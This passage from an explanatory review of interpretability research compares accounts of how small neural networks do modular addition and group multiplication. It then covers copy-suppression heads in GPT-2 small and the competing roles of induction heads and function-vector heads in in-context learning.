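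A second measure, distance irrelevance, groups the inputs by a − b and compares how much the right answer's score varies within a group with how much it varies overall. It is near 0 if a − b determines the score and near 1 if a − b hardly matters. It was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the ordinary one.

The third test was an intervention. When a network has several circles, each can compensate where the others are weak, which makes the pizza's factor hard to see. Zhong and colleagues therefore kept only the two embedding dimensions that held one circle. A pizza should then fail on pairs that are nearly opposite on that circle, while a clock's accuracy should not depend on a − b. The constant-attention network's accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b. It got 32.8% of all sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three. The ordinary network's accuracy did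 not depend on a − b and was still 100% with three circles.

With only one frequency left, Zhong and colleagues could also compare both formulas with the constant-attention network's scores for every combination of a, b and c. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the clock formula about 75%, which is strong evidence that this network doesn't use the clock. The ordinary network fitted the clock formula less well than the constant-attention network fitted the pizza formula. When one frequency was isolated, the ordinary network's scores varied with a + b, which the clock doesn't predict, and Zhong and colleagues could only conjecture that the last step was imperfect.

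They then trained many networks with attention partway between constant and ordinary. Most networks with clean circles scored as pizzas when attention was weak and as clocks when it was strong, and wider networks needed stronger attention to become clocks. They eventually got a network with fully ordinary attention to score as a pizza by making it eight times wider than usual, which showed that attention does not always lead to a clock.

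Both accounts also left out a large share of the networks. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had clean circles, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. In others, the embeddings formed lines or looping curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for future work.

### Numerical integration

Zhong and colleagues had shown that the pizza network's nonlinear layer doubles the angle, but their evidence came mainly from checking the layer's output. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, worked out how a few hundred neurons do this together.

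Each neuron has a phase φ, which determines the angle at which it responds most. Its output weights form a wave with a phase of almost exactly 2φ. Apart from the pizza's factor, the sum over many such neurons approximates an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

Here φ runs from −π to π, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to an estimate of the area under a curve. In the main network that Yip and colleagues studied, which had 512 neurons and four main frequencies, the sum of the rectangles was within 3 to 5% of the integral.

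They trained 151 networks to see how general the mechanism was. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and its output, as the explanation requires. Across those 100 networks, the approximation error was below 10% for 82% of the frequencies they examined. So the mechanism is common, but some networks do not follow it closely.

Yip and colleagues studied only constant-attention networks, which were expected to use the pizza algorithm. Yet the clock formula fitted the main network's scores better, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.98 compared with 0.86 for the pizza. To find out why, they split ReLU(x) into x/2 and |x|/2. The scores produced by the absolute-value half alone fitted the pizza formula better, with an R² of 0.99 compared with 0.85 for the clock. The network did contain the pizza algorithm, but another part obscured it in the full scores.

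They traced this to weaker waves in the same neurons. Most neurons also respond a little at twice their main frequency, and this adds a term proportional to

−cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c))

For 1 + 7 on the clock face, the first factor is −cos(180°) = 1, so this term is strongest where the pizza gives no answer. If the network adds just a quarter of this term to the pizza's score, the overall factor ranges from 0.25 to 0.75 instead of from 0 to 1. This looks more like the clock's constant factor, even though the network hasn't added two angles by multiplying.

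Zhong and colleagues had already seen extra circles with the same formula, which they named "accompanying pizzas". These mattered little by the end of training: without them, the network was still 99.7% accurate. They suggest that weight decay, a penalty that shrinks weights during training, had pruned them. They set weight decay to 2, while Yip and colleagues set it to 0.01, which may be why the extra waves mattered more in the later study.

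The isolation test keeps one circle and removes its companion, so the 99% fit describes a circle working alone. In the complete network, the companion can cancel much of the dependence on a − b, so a researcher who looked only at the scores could easily mistake the pizza algorithm for the clock algorithm.

### An approximate Chinese remainder theorem

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) tried to reconcile the accounts by describing them more abstractly in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They started from the Chinese remainder theorem, which reduces a problem with a large modulus to several with smaller ones. For example, if a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to an evenly spaced set of numbers, or coset,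 and only one number belongs to both sets.

A prime modulus such as 59 cannot be split up in this way. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks use approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that a neuron treats similarly. On a circle with frequency 17, for instance, numbers that differ by 7 are neighbours, because 17 × 7 = 119 is one more than twice 59. On a circle with frequency 3, numbers that differ by 20 are neighbours. If the right answer is 0, both circles give 0 a score of 1. The first circle gives the wrong answer 7 a score of 0.99, but the second gives it −0.62. When the network adds the scores, 0 gets 2 and 7 gets about 0.37.

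McCracken and colleagues prove that, for a modulus n, about log n randomly chosen frequencies are enough to separate the right answer from the rest with high probability. The number of frequencies in their trained clocks, pizzas and plain networks without attention grew at about this rate as the modulus increased. When they replaced neurons with simple fitted waves, the networks stayed fully accurate across many training settings. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, networks favoured frequencies that give exact cosets.

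These results support the view that different networks combine several wave-like features in the same general way, but they provide little evidence about whether the clock and the pizza differ. McCracken and colleagues note in their proof that all sinusoidal functions satisfy their theorem about approximate cosets. The clock and pizza accounts both use sinusoidal features, so this evidence is about equally likely under either. McCracken and colleagues also wrote that "very different" pizza or clock circuits could compute the features. At this stage, they were proposing one abstract algorithm with two possible implementations.

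### The same disc in both networks

Later in 2025, several of the same researchers made a stronger claim. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that the supposed clocks and pizzas also use the same intermediate representation. Their argument starts from a formula for what a "simple neuron" in the first nonlinear layer receives as input:

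N(a, b) = cos(wa + φL) + cos(wb + φR)

The neuron adds a wave in a to a wave in b, each with its own phase. If the two phases are equal, the formula becomes

N(a, b) = (cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ

A group of such neurons then combines only two quantities, cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb. These are twice the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint, and plotting them for every input gives a disc. If the phases differ independently, the group combines four quantities, cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb. These describe a torus, the surface of a doughnut, on which a and b each have their own angle. The clock's circle of sums cannot appear in either case, because it requires products that simple neurons do not receive.

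To see which case real networks fall into, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. They recorded each neuron's input for all 3,481 pairs and grouped neurons with the same main frequency. They then took one group from each network and looked for the few dimensions that captured most of its variation. In both networks, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance, and the points formed the same disc.

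This is the most important evidence in the dispute because it concerns the original networks and the point on which the two accounts disagree. If attention had already added the angles, the neurons after it would have received a circle that depended only on a + b. They received the pizza's disc instead, so the clock account seems to be wrong about the input to these neurons, though a single group is a small sample of the clock network.

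### Comparing many trained networks

To check that the two networks were typical, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained many more networks, of four kinds. Two kinds had attention, one constant and the other ordinary. Of the two kinds without attention, the "additive" networks added the embeddings of a and b before the nonlinear layer, and the "concatenating" networks placed them side by side. For each neuron, they recorded which input pair produced the strongest response. A simple neuron with equal phases responds most strongly when a = b, so the pattern of these pairs shows how well the phases match.

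It is unclear whether they trained 703 networks or 2,812. The main text gives 703 as the total across the four kinds, but two appendices give 703 for each kind. Either number is large enough to show that a pattern does not come from one lucky training run.

They compared the kinds of network using maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions that is 0 when they are identical. For the location of the strongest response, the distance between the two attention types was 0.02 or 0.03 (the caption and the table differ). The additive network was 0.10 from the constant-attention type and 0.12 from the ordinary type. The concatenating network was between 0.17 and 0.29 from the others.

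They also counted the holes in the shapes formed by groups of neurons, in 100 networks of each kind at each depth from one to three layers. In the first layer, both attention types and the additive network mostly produced discs, while the concatenating network produced a torus. The two attention types gave almost identical results at every depth.

With samples this large, even tiny differences are statistically significant, so the p-values are of little use and the size of the distance matters more. The choice of what to measure matters too. An appendix applies the same distance to the two older tests, and the attention types no longer look nearly identical:

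| What was compared | Constant vs ordinary attention | Constant attention vs additive | Ordinary attention vs additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of strongest response | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.21 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Gradient symmetry | 0.78 | 1.27 | 0.97 |

The method adjusts to the spread of each dataset, so the rows are not on exactly the same scale, but the gap of 0.78 in gradient symmetry is hard to dismiss. The appendix's table labels it a "very strong difference", while the accompanying text describes the distance between the attention types as small. The appendix also concludes that networks with attention are "far from vector addition", which seems to conflict with the main finding that they all form the vector-addition disc.

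Training conditions could also have affected the comparison. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used different learning rates and weight decay for the two attention types, and both differed from the settings that Zhong and colleagues had used. Zhong and colleagues found that changing the width alone could switch the learned algorithm from clock to pizza, so other settings might also affect which algorithm a network learns. This would not change the result for the published networks.

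### Has anybody explained the gradient difference?

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that the older tests mostly detect whether a neuron's two phases are equal. The concatenating networks are good evidence for this, because they have low gradient symmetry and high distance irrelevance, the supposed signs of a clock, but no attention with which to multiply anything. Low gradient symmetry can therefore be evidence that a network is not a pizza without showing that it is a clock.

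It is less clear that unequal phases explain the ordinary-attention networks. If a neuron's phases differ by an angle δ, roughly sin²(δ/2) of its variance lies outside the disc. For this to stay below 1%, as in the published clock, δ must be less than about 11 degrees. The gradient similarity for that neuron would still be about 98%, far above the 33% that Zhong and colleagues reported. This does not rule out the explanation, because effects from different neurons can partly cancel and other groups in the network may have less equal phases, but it suggests that something else is involved.

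Attention is an obvious candidate to explain the difference between constant-attention and ordinary networks. Slightly changing an embedding changes the information that the attention layer passes on in both, but in an ordinary network it can also change the attention weights. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that a few first-layer neurons in ordinary-attention networks contain a second wave that depends on a + b, in addition to the simple-neuron formula. They conclude that attention acts as a weak nonlinearity and does a little of the multiplication it was thought to do in the clock account.

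That could reconcile the disc with the gradients, because a component can be small on actual inputs and still change quickly when an embedding changes slightly. A fairly simple test would be to hold the attention weights fixed and measure gradient symmetry again. If symmetry rose to nearly 100%, changes in attention would account for most of the difference. Their explanation is plausible, but their comparisons do not isolate the effect of attention in this way.

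### What "the same algorithm" means

The clock and the pizza are different computations, unlike the XOR formulas with reversed labels, which describe the same one. The clock needs a circle of sums before the nonlinear layer and the pizza needs a disc, so replacing one with the other would change what the network's neurons receive. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues claim that there is one algorithm, they mean that the clock is possible but does not arise naturally in these networks. If they are right, their result is closer to refuting the clock than to merging the two accounts, although the traces of multiplication in ordinary attention mean that the clock was not entirely wrong.

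Their broader claim is that all four kinds of network compute the same map from a torus to a circle. Written out, this map uses the same products as the clock's second step. But any network that represents its inputs as angles on circles and the right answer as the angle of their sum has to approximate this map, whatever it does in between. McCracken and colleagues make a similar point about their own abstraction, the approximate Chinese remainder theorem. They place it at the first of three levels distinguished by the neuroscientist David Marr: what problem a system solves, how it solves it, and how its parts physically carry this out. Zhong and colleagues were asking about the second level, and networks can solve the same problem in different ways.

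There still seem to be two mechanisms at that second level, but they divide the networks differently than Zhong and colleagues did. Networks with either kind of attention mostly form a disc, as additive networks do, while concatenating networks form a torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count these as one family because a torus can be flattened into a disc, but flattening loses information. With a modulus of 12 and a frequency of 1, every neuron in a disc group receives zero for both 1 + 7 and 2 + 8, so the group cannot distinguish the two sums, whereas a torus group can because it still has the separate angles of both numbers.

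## What have the weights settled that interventions could not?

Modular addition is one of a family of tasks in which a network combines two elements of a group. A harder one is combining permutations of five objects. Two teams trained the same kind of network on this task and disagreed about the algorithm it learned, and each team's interventions supported its own account. A third team then found structure in the weights that both had missed.

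### Groups, cosets and matrices

A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements to get an element of the set. Combining any element with the identity leaves it unchanged. Every element has an inverse, and combining the two gives the identity. The rule also satisfies a(bc) = (ab)c. The remainders from 0 to 58 form a group under addition modulo 59. The six permutations of three objects also form a group, in which combining two permutations means doing one after the other. The order matters in this group, since swapping the first two places of ABC and then the last two gives BCA, while doing the swaps in the opposite order gives CAB.

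A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group. For example, the identity and the swap of places 1 and 2 form a subgroup of the six permutations of three objects. They are the two permutations that leave the object in place 3 where it is. Following each with a swap of places 1 and 3 gives the two permutations that move that object to place 1, and this pair is a coset of the subgroup. The six permutations divide into three such cosets, according to where the object in place 3 ends up. If we make the extra swap first, the cosets depend instead on which object ends up in place 3.

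A representation assigns a matrix to each element of the group, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. If we put three objects at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each permutation becomes a rotation or reflection of the plane, which we can write as a 2 × 2 matrix. This representation is irreducible, meaning it doesn't split into smaller ones, because no line through the centre of the triangle stays in place under all six moves. The 3 × 3 matrices that shuffle three coordinates are reducible, because they never move a point whose coordinates are all equal. Another representation, the sign, is one-dimensional and equals 1 for permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the others.

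### Multiplying matrices

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks on several groups, mainly the 120 permutations of five objects. The network receives two permutations, x and y, and has to output xy, the permutation that results from doing y first and then x. There are 14,400 possible pairs. The main network has one layer of 128 neurons. Each neuron adds a number that depends on x to a number that depends on y, and applies ReLU, which turns a negative sum into zero. The output weights turn the neurons' activations into a score for each possible answer z.

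Chughtai and colleagues argued that the network stores a matrix ρ(x) for each permutation, multiplies ρ(x) by ρ(y), and gives each answer the score

tr(ρ(x)ρ(y)ρ(z⁻¹))

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. If z is the right answer, the three matrices multiply to the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. In the triangle example, the trace is 2 for the identity, 0 for the three swaps and −1 for the other two permutations. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the clock's score is a special case.

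Several findings supported this account. The input weights consisted almost entirely of two representations, the sign and the "standard" one, which places the five objects at five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. The traces of these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's scores. Most of the neurons' activity depended on ρ(x) or ρ(y) separately, and only about 11% of the variance in the neurons for the standard representation followed the product ρ(xy). Chughtai and colleagues found that removing the rest of the activity made no difference, but removing the part that followed ρ(xy) raised the loss (the penalty for wrong or uncertain answers) from about 0.000002 to 7.55. Giving all 120 answers equal probability would produce a lower loss, 4.79.

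They found similar results for seven groups, but worked out how the neurons could carry out the multiplication only for one-dimensional representations, where each matrix is a single number.

### Checking cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024), Stander, Yu and colleagues used the same set-up but reached a different conclusion. They trained 128 networks on permutations of five objects and 100 on permutations of six. When they plotted the numbers that a neuron received from one of its two inputs, they saw only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup. The group of permutations of five objects has only 156 subgroups, so they could test every neuron against all of them. Most neurons were almost perfectly constant on each coset of one of these subgroups.

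One of their example neurons can detect whether the permutation xy moves the object in place 5 to place 1. First, y moves that object to place k, and the neuron receives −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 from y when k is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. Then x moves the object in place j to place 1, and the neuron receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 from x when j is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The two numbers cancel exactly when j = k, which is when xy moves the object in place 5 to place 1.

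If the sum is positive, the neuron activates and raises the scores of permutations that don't make this move. If the sum is negative, the neuron outputs zero, so other neurons with the signs reversed must cover those cases. Each of the 25 pairs of places corresponds to a possible move, and knowing which moves did not happen is enough to identify the permutation.

Stander and colleagues derived several predictions from this account and tested them by changing the networks:

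- Exchanging the weights for x and y should ruin the network, because they track different kinds of cosets.
- Reversing the sign of one input should also ruin it. Reversing both should do no harm, because sums of zero remain zero.
- Replacing the neurons' usual rule with the absolute value should help, because each neuron could then respond to negative sums as well.
- Noise centred on 1 should do more damage than noise centred on −1, because it pushes sums of zero above the threshold.

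All these predictions held. The absolute value, for example, cut the average loss from about 2 millionths to less than 1 trillionth.

Stander and colleagues also argued against the matrix account directly. Apart from the sign representation, they could not find the matrices in the weights or any evidence that the neurons multiplied them. The matrix account also does not predict that neurons will be constant on cosets. Neurons that tracked the same coset had output weights with an average correlation of 81.4%. The correlation was about zero for neurons that tracked different but related subgroups, even though they often used the same representation. Stander and colleagues could also explain why the scores match the traces, because the number of cosets that z shares with the right answer rises and falls with the trace.

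### What both accounts had missed

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, looked more closely at which combinations of matrix entries each neuron used. In the standard representation, these combinations came from the five evenly spaced points, and every permutation maps this set of points to itself. They call a set of vectors with this property a ρ-set. In the triangle example, the three corners form a ρ-set.

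Each neuron belongs to a pair of these points, b and b′, and all the neurons for one set share a fixed vector a. The neurons together give each answer the score

−Σ (b·ρ(z)b′) · ReLU[b·ρ(x)a − a·ρ(y)b′]

where the sum runs over all pairs of points. Since x and y only rearrange the points, we can relabel the points in the sum without changing the total. This gives

−Σ (b·ρ(g)b′) · ReLU[a·b − a·b′], with g = x⁻¹zy⁻¹

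The score therefore depends only on g, which is the identity exactly when z is the right answer.

For the triangle, suppose the corners are at distance 1 from the centre and their products with a are 1, 0 and −1. Each corner has a product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with either of the others. For the right answer, pairs with b = b′ contribute nothing, because the ReLU term is zero, and the other pairs contribute 0.5 × (1 + 1 + 2) = 2. A wrong answer moves some corners onto others, which turns some of these positive terms negative. Two of the wrong answers score 0.5 and the other three score −1.

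The traces for the same six answers are 2, three zeros and two −1s. They differ from the other scores but explain 80% of the variance in those scores. A close match between a network's scores and the traces, like the one Chughtai and colleagues found, is therefore weak evidence that the network computes traces.

Wu and colleagues prove that the weights connecting an input to a neuron fit their description if and only if they use a single irreducible representation and are constant on cosets, the properties the two earlier teams reported. Neither property guarantees the other. The trace uses a single representation but is not constant on cosets, because in a representation like the standard one only the identity reaches the maximum. Many functions that are constant on cosets mix several representations. Each earlier team had described individual neurons correctly but incompletely, and neither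 had a precise account of how the neurons worked together.

The new account also explains an earlier puzzle. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to prefer representations with fewer dimensions, but over 50 training runs, networks learned the standard representation much more often than another that also has four dimensions. Wu and colleagues explain the difference by the smallest set of points for each representation, which has five members for the standard one and ten for the other. Covering every pair of points therefore takes at least 25 neurons for the standard representation and 100 for the other, and these networks have only 128. Ranking all the representations by the size of these sets, smallest first, matches how often networks learned them, while ranking them by dimension does not. This is weaker evidence than a successful prediction because Wu and colleagues already knew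 the frequencies, though they did not design their account to fit them.

### From an account to a proof

To test the accounts, Wu and colleagues turned each one into a program that proves a lower bound on a network's accuracy. They adapted this method from Gross and colleagues (2024, cited by Wu and colleagues), who had used it on networks that find the largest of four numbers. The program, or verifier, takes the weights and a description of what each neuron supposedly does. It must never return a number higher than the true accuracy, even if the description is wrong. A program that always returns 0% meets this condition but is useless. Running the network on all 14,400 pairs gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the network.

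The verifier has four steps:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the account exactly and is otherwise as close as possible to the real one.
2. It calculates the idealised network's margin, which is the gap between its score for the right answer and its highest score for a wrong one.
3. It compares the two sets of weights to find the most by which the real network's scores could reduce this gap.
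4. It counts the pairs for which the margin is larger than the possible reduction. On these pairs the real network must be right.

In the triangle example, the margin is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. If every score in the real network is within 0.7 of its idealised value, the margin can shrink by at most 1.4, so the right answer still scores highest.

A good account reduces the computation these steps require. In the new account, the score depends only on g, so the margin is the same for every pair and the verifier can find it by running the idealised network once. For a group with n elements, the verifier's time per neuron grows with n², while the time to check every pair grows with n³ per neuron.

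Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on permutations of five objects. Checking every pair took 2.20 seconds on average and showed that the networks were essentially perfect. The verifier based on the new account took 0.75 seconds and gave an average bound of 50.4%, with bounds close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the rest. The verifier based on cosets gave a bound of 0% for every network.

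The proofs are useful for testing how much of a network an account captures, since the networks' accuracy could be measured without them. Anything the account leaves out increases the possible distance between the real network and the idealised one. Wu and colleagues ran the procedure that labels the neurons several times for each network and kept the labels that gave the highest bound. The bounds are still valid, because no choice of labels can produce one that is too high, but the 0.75 seconds doesn't include this work, so the saving in time looks larger than it was.

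Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found two ways in which 45 of them departed from the account. In some, the vector a was not the same for all the neurons. These networks had higher losses and larger weights, so training had probably settled on a worse solution. In others, some pairs of points had no neuron. Wu and colleagues suspect that these networks approximate the full sum the way the pizza networks approximate an integral, but haven't shown this. Among the 55 networks without either problem, the average bound was 91.7%.

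The account covers other groups less well. The same problems affected 48% of networks trained on permutations of four objects and 78% of those trained on the even permutations of five. The method also failed to give a useful bound on the loss, which measures a network's confidence as well as its accuracy.

The 0% bound for cosets is not strong evidence against the coset account. Wu and colleagues wrote the verifier themselves, and they had to use worst-case assumptions about the output weights because the account doesn't specify them exactly. They acknowledge that some of these assumptions may have been too pessimistic. They consider a high bound strong evidence for an account, but don't think a low bound counts as strongly against it.

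### The same interventions on a different network

The results of the interventions that had supported the coset account still needed explaining. Wu and colleagues repeated those interventions on 128 networks trained on addition modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups except the identity alone and the whole group, so these networks cannot be using the coset algorithm.

| Change to the network | Accuracy on permutations of five (Stander and colleagues) | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 (Wu and colleagues) |
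|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the weights for x and y | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of one input | 0% | 0% |
| Use the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise centred on 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise centred on −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every change had an effect in the same direction. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value also reduced the loss in the addition networks, from 0.071 to 0.0045. Stander and colleagues had called this effect very strange and counted it against the matrix account. Wu and colleagues explain it by splitting ReLU into s/2 and |s|/2, the same halves that Yip and colleagues used for the pizza networks. In Wu and colleagues' account, the s/2 parts cancel when the network adds up its neurons, so switching to the absolute value roughly doubles the scores and makes a network that is already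 right more confident.

These results were very probable if the coset account was true, but they were also probable if it was false. The interventions were still worth doing, because a network that kept working with one sign reversed would have been strong evidence against the account. But the actual results did little to support it over any other algorithm in which the two inputs cancel. The ablations used to support the matrix account have a similar weakness, because removing whatever depends on the combined permutation should ruin any network that computes that permutation.

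The dispute ended with the two earlier accounts partly combined. All 100 networks had both of the properties that the earlier teams had described, and the new account explains how the two fit together. But the evidence for the complete mechanism is strong in only about half of the networks, and it is still unclear how the others combine their neurons. These networks are also tiny, and such proofs could take far more work for a large model.

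### An attention head that works against the right answer

Weights have also helped to explain part of a real language model. In the sentence about John and Mary, some of GPT-2 small's attention heads lower the score of "Mary", the right answer. Wang and colleagues called these "negative" heads. Olsson and colleagues (2022) had found heads in other models that respond to repeated sequences. If "A B" appeared earlier and "A" appears again, these heads lower the score of "B". Researchers have called them "anti-induction" heads, because induction heads raise that score. Each label described behaviour on one narrow task, so the two weren't strictly rivals, but they suggested different specialised functions.

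*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) proposed that the two behaviours come from a single, more general function of head 10.7 in GPT-2 small. Given the text "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier parts of the model predict "love" because it has already appeared. The head detects this prediction, attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the word's score, which makes "war" more likely. In a sample of ordinary text where the head helped the model most, about 80% of cases fitted this pattern.

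McDougall and colleagues used the weights to study a head across the model's whole vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens, rather than only in sampled text. One part of a head's weights determines which tokens it attends to, and another determines how attending to a token changes the model's scores for the next token. The researchers multiplied these weights by the model's vectors for every token in the vocabulary. In 84.70% of cases, a token the head attends to is among the ten whose scores fall most. In 95.72% of cases, when the model is predicting a token, the head attends to that token more than to any other.

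The second result could have had another explanation. GPT-2 small uses the same table of vectors to read tokens and to predict them, so the head might attend to any vector that resembles the one it already has. McDougall and colleagues tested this by replacing the vectors for predicted tokens with the vectors for tokens the model had just read. The match became much weaker, so the head seems to respond specifically to predictions. In real text, when the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten whose scores were most suppressed 78.24% of the time, fairly close to the figure from the weights. Many of the exceptions were words such as "of" and "the".

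The evidence that copy suppression also explains anti-induction is less direct. Across several models, heads that suppressed names in the John and Mary task also tended to suppress repeated random tokens, and head 10.7 scored higher on both behaviours than any other head in GPT-2 small. This suggests a shared mechanism, but McDougall and colleagues did not analyse the weights of the heads in larger models where Olsson and colleagues first saw anti-induction.

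### How much of the head copy suppression explains

Weights alone could not show how much of the head's work was copy suppression, so McDougall and colleagues returned to ablation. They removed everything the head did except lower the scores of tokens that the model was already predicting. They then measured how much the model's predictions changed, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The share explained is

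1 − (change when only copy suppression remains) / (change when the head's whole direct effect is gone)

This came to 76.9%, but the figure depends on the measure. It was 82% for the head's average effect on the loss but only 45% for the size of its effect in individual cases, whether helpful or harmful. The test is also fairly lenient. Many other heads in the last few layers scored above 50% on parts of it, although head 10.7 scored highest on the full test.

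Copy suppression also complicates ablation experiments on other parts of the model. When McDougall and colleagues removed the three main heads that copy "Mary" to the output, later heads partly made up for the loss. Two negative heads accounted for 39% of this compensation, because they stopped pushing down the score for "Mary" when there was no strong prediction of it to suppress. A researcher who relied on the ablation alone would therefore underestimate how much the copying heads normally contribute.

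The account does not fully explain when the head attends to a token. If the head responded only to predictions, the part of its input that points along the predicted token's vector should be enough to reproduce its attention. When McDougall and colleagues kept only that part, they recovered 25% of the head's effect, or 61% after adjustments such as treating "prison" and "prisons" as related. In the John and Mary task, the rest of the input mattered slightly more than the predicted token's vector, and the researchers do not know what the rest represents.

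McDougall and colleagues also don't know why training produces suppressing heads. The heads might make the model less overconfident, correct earlier parts of the model that copy too readily, or counteract a side effect of using one table of vectors for both reading and predicting. They suggest checking models saved at different points in training to see whether suppressing heads appear at the same time as copying heads.

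## What have training records and retraining settled?

Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, show when a mechanism formed and what else changed at about the same time. But two things that appear together may have a common cause. Retraining with one factor changed, such as the data or the loss, can separate the possible causes, but it requires much more computation than examining checkpoints and produces a different network from the one in dispute.

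### Induction heads and learning from a prompt

A good language model continues the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" with "Cairo". The dispute over linear regression was about which algorithm a transformer uses to learn from examples like these. Researchers have also disagreed about which attention heads are responsible for this learning in real language models.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, credited induction heads with much of in-context learning. These attention heads continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. An induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer that copies into each token some information about the token before it. If a story has already mentioned "the Dursleys" and the model now reads "the Durs", the induction head finds the token that followed "Durs" last time and raises the score of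 "leys".

Olsson and colleagues measured learning from the prompt by comparing a model's loss on the 50th token of a text with its loss on the 500th. Early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, the difference jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of loss), then stayed there. Induction heads formed during the same period. Models with only one layer, which cannot build an induction head in this way, showed neither change.

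Olsson and colleagues gave three reasons for caution about this timing. They had only 15 checkpoints for the large models, so some changes were likely to coincide by chance. The models might also have learned something more basic in that period, such as how to combine layers, that made both induction heads and other mechanisms possible. Finally, the mechanism behind a score could change after the jump even if the score stays constant.

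They therefore retrained models with a small change to the architecture. An attention head decides where to look by comparing its query with a key for each earlier token. In the changed models, each head could mix a token's key with the key of the token before it:

new keyⱼ = s · keyⱼ + (1 − s) · keyⱼ₋₁

where training sets s between 0 and 1. This lets a single layer do induction. One-layer models now acquired the ability they had lacked, and deeper models acquired it earlier than before. That makes a coincidence unlikely, although the change could also have helped other mechanisms that depend on pairs of neighbouring tokens.

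In small attention-only models, ablation showed that induction heads caused almost all of the token-loss difference. Olsson and colleagues did not run ablations on their largest models, and they called their overall case preliminary and indirect.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) supports their account with a network trained on a minimal synthetic task. The network's behaviour reduces to 19 numbers. Three of these make up an induction head, and they grew as the loss dropped. When the researchers retrained the network with only those three free to change, the head emerged as before, or slightly sooner. The induction head was therefore sufficient for this task, but the task is far simpler than naming capitals.

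### The case for function-vector heads

Meanwhile, two other teams had found attention heads that seem to represent the task itself. Researchers can take the output of these heads on prompts that ask for capitals, add it to the model's activations on a prompt with no useful examples, and get the model to name a capital. They call this output a function vector.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They measured induction by showing a model a random sequence twice and recording how much each head attended to the token that should come next. To measure the other mechanism, they averaged each head's output over ordinary prompts for a task. They then shuffled the answers in the prompts, so the examples no longer demonstrated the task, and inserted the head's average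 output. A head scored highly if this made the right answer more probable.

The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score were mostly different heads. The two sets didn't overlap in seven models, and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the others. But the scores were correlated, and in most models the top function-vector heads scored around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Ablating induction heads could therefore do damage because some of them also carried function vectors.

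Yin and Steinhardt first removed heads without regard to the overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads. Accuracy on 19 tasks fell most when they removed function-vector heads, less when they removed induction heads, and least when they removed random heads. They then repeated the ablations without removing the shared heads. When they removed induction heads, they kept any that were also in the top 2% of function-vector heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads did. Removing the remaining function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

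In the seven models without overlap, this rule changed nothing until the ablations removed more than 2% of the heads. Beyond that point, without the rule, the list of induction heads would start to include leading function-vector heads, which probably explains why the two unrestricted ablations looked more alike as the lists grew.

The choice of measure also mattered. Olsson and colleagues used the token-loss difference, while Yin and Steinhardt mainly counted right answers on tasks with examples. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did, though the gap shrank in larger models. Much of the disagreement was therefore about two different abilities, both called "in-context learning". Model size explains some of the rest, since the two kinds of head mattered about equally for task accuracy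 in the smallest model.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same split in three more models, with function-vector heads mattering more for tasks and induction heads mattering more for the token-loss difference. When the researchers removed larger shares of the heads, the models that had gained layers during training or reused their layers relied more on induction heads than the standard model did.

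### Does one kind of head grow out of the other?

Yin and Steinhardt also examined eight checkpoints from each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the heads that ended up carrying function vectors had earlier scored highly on induction, and their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed from a function-vector head into an induction head.

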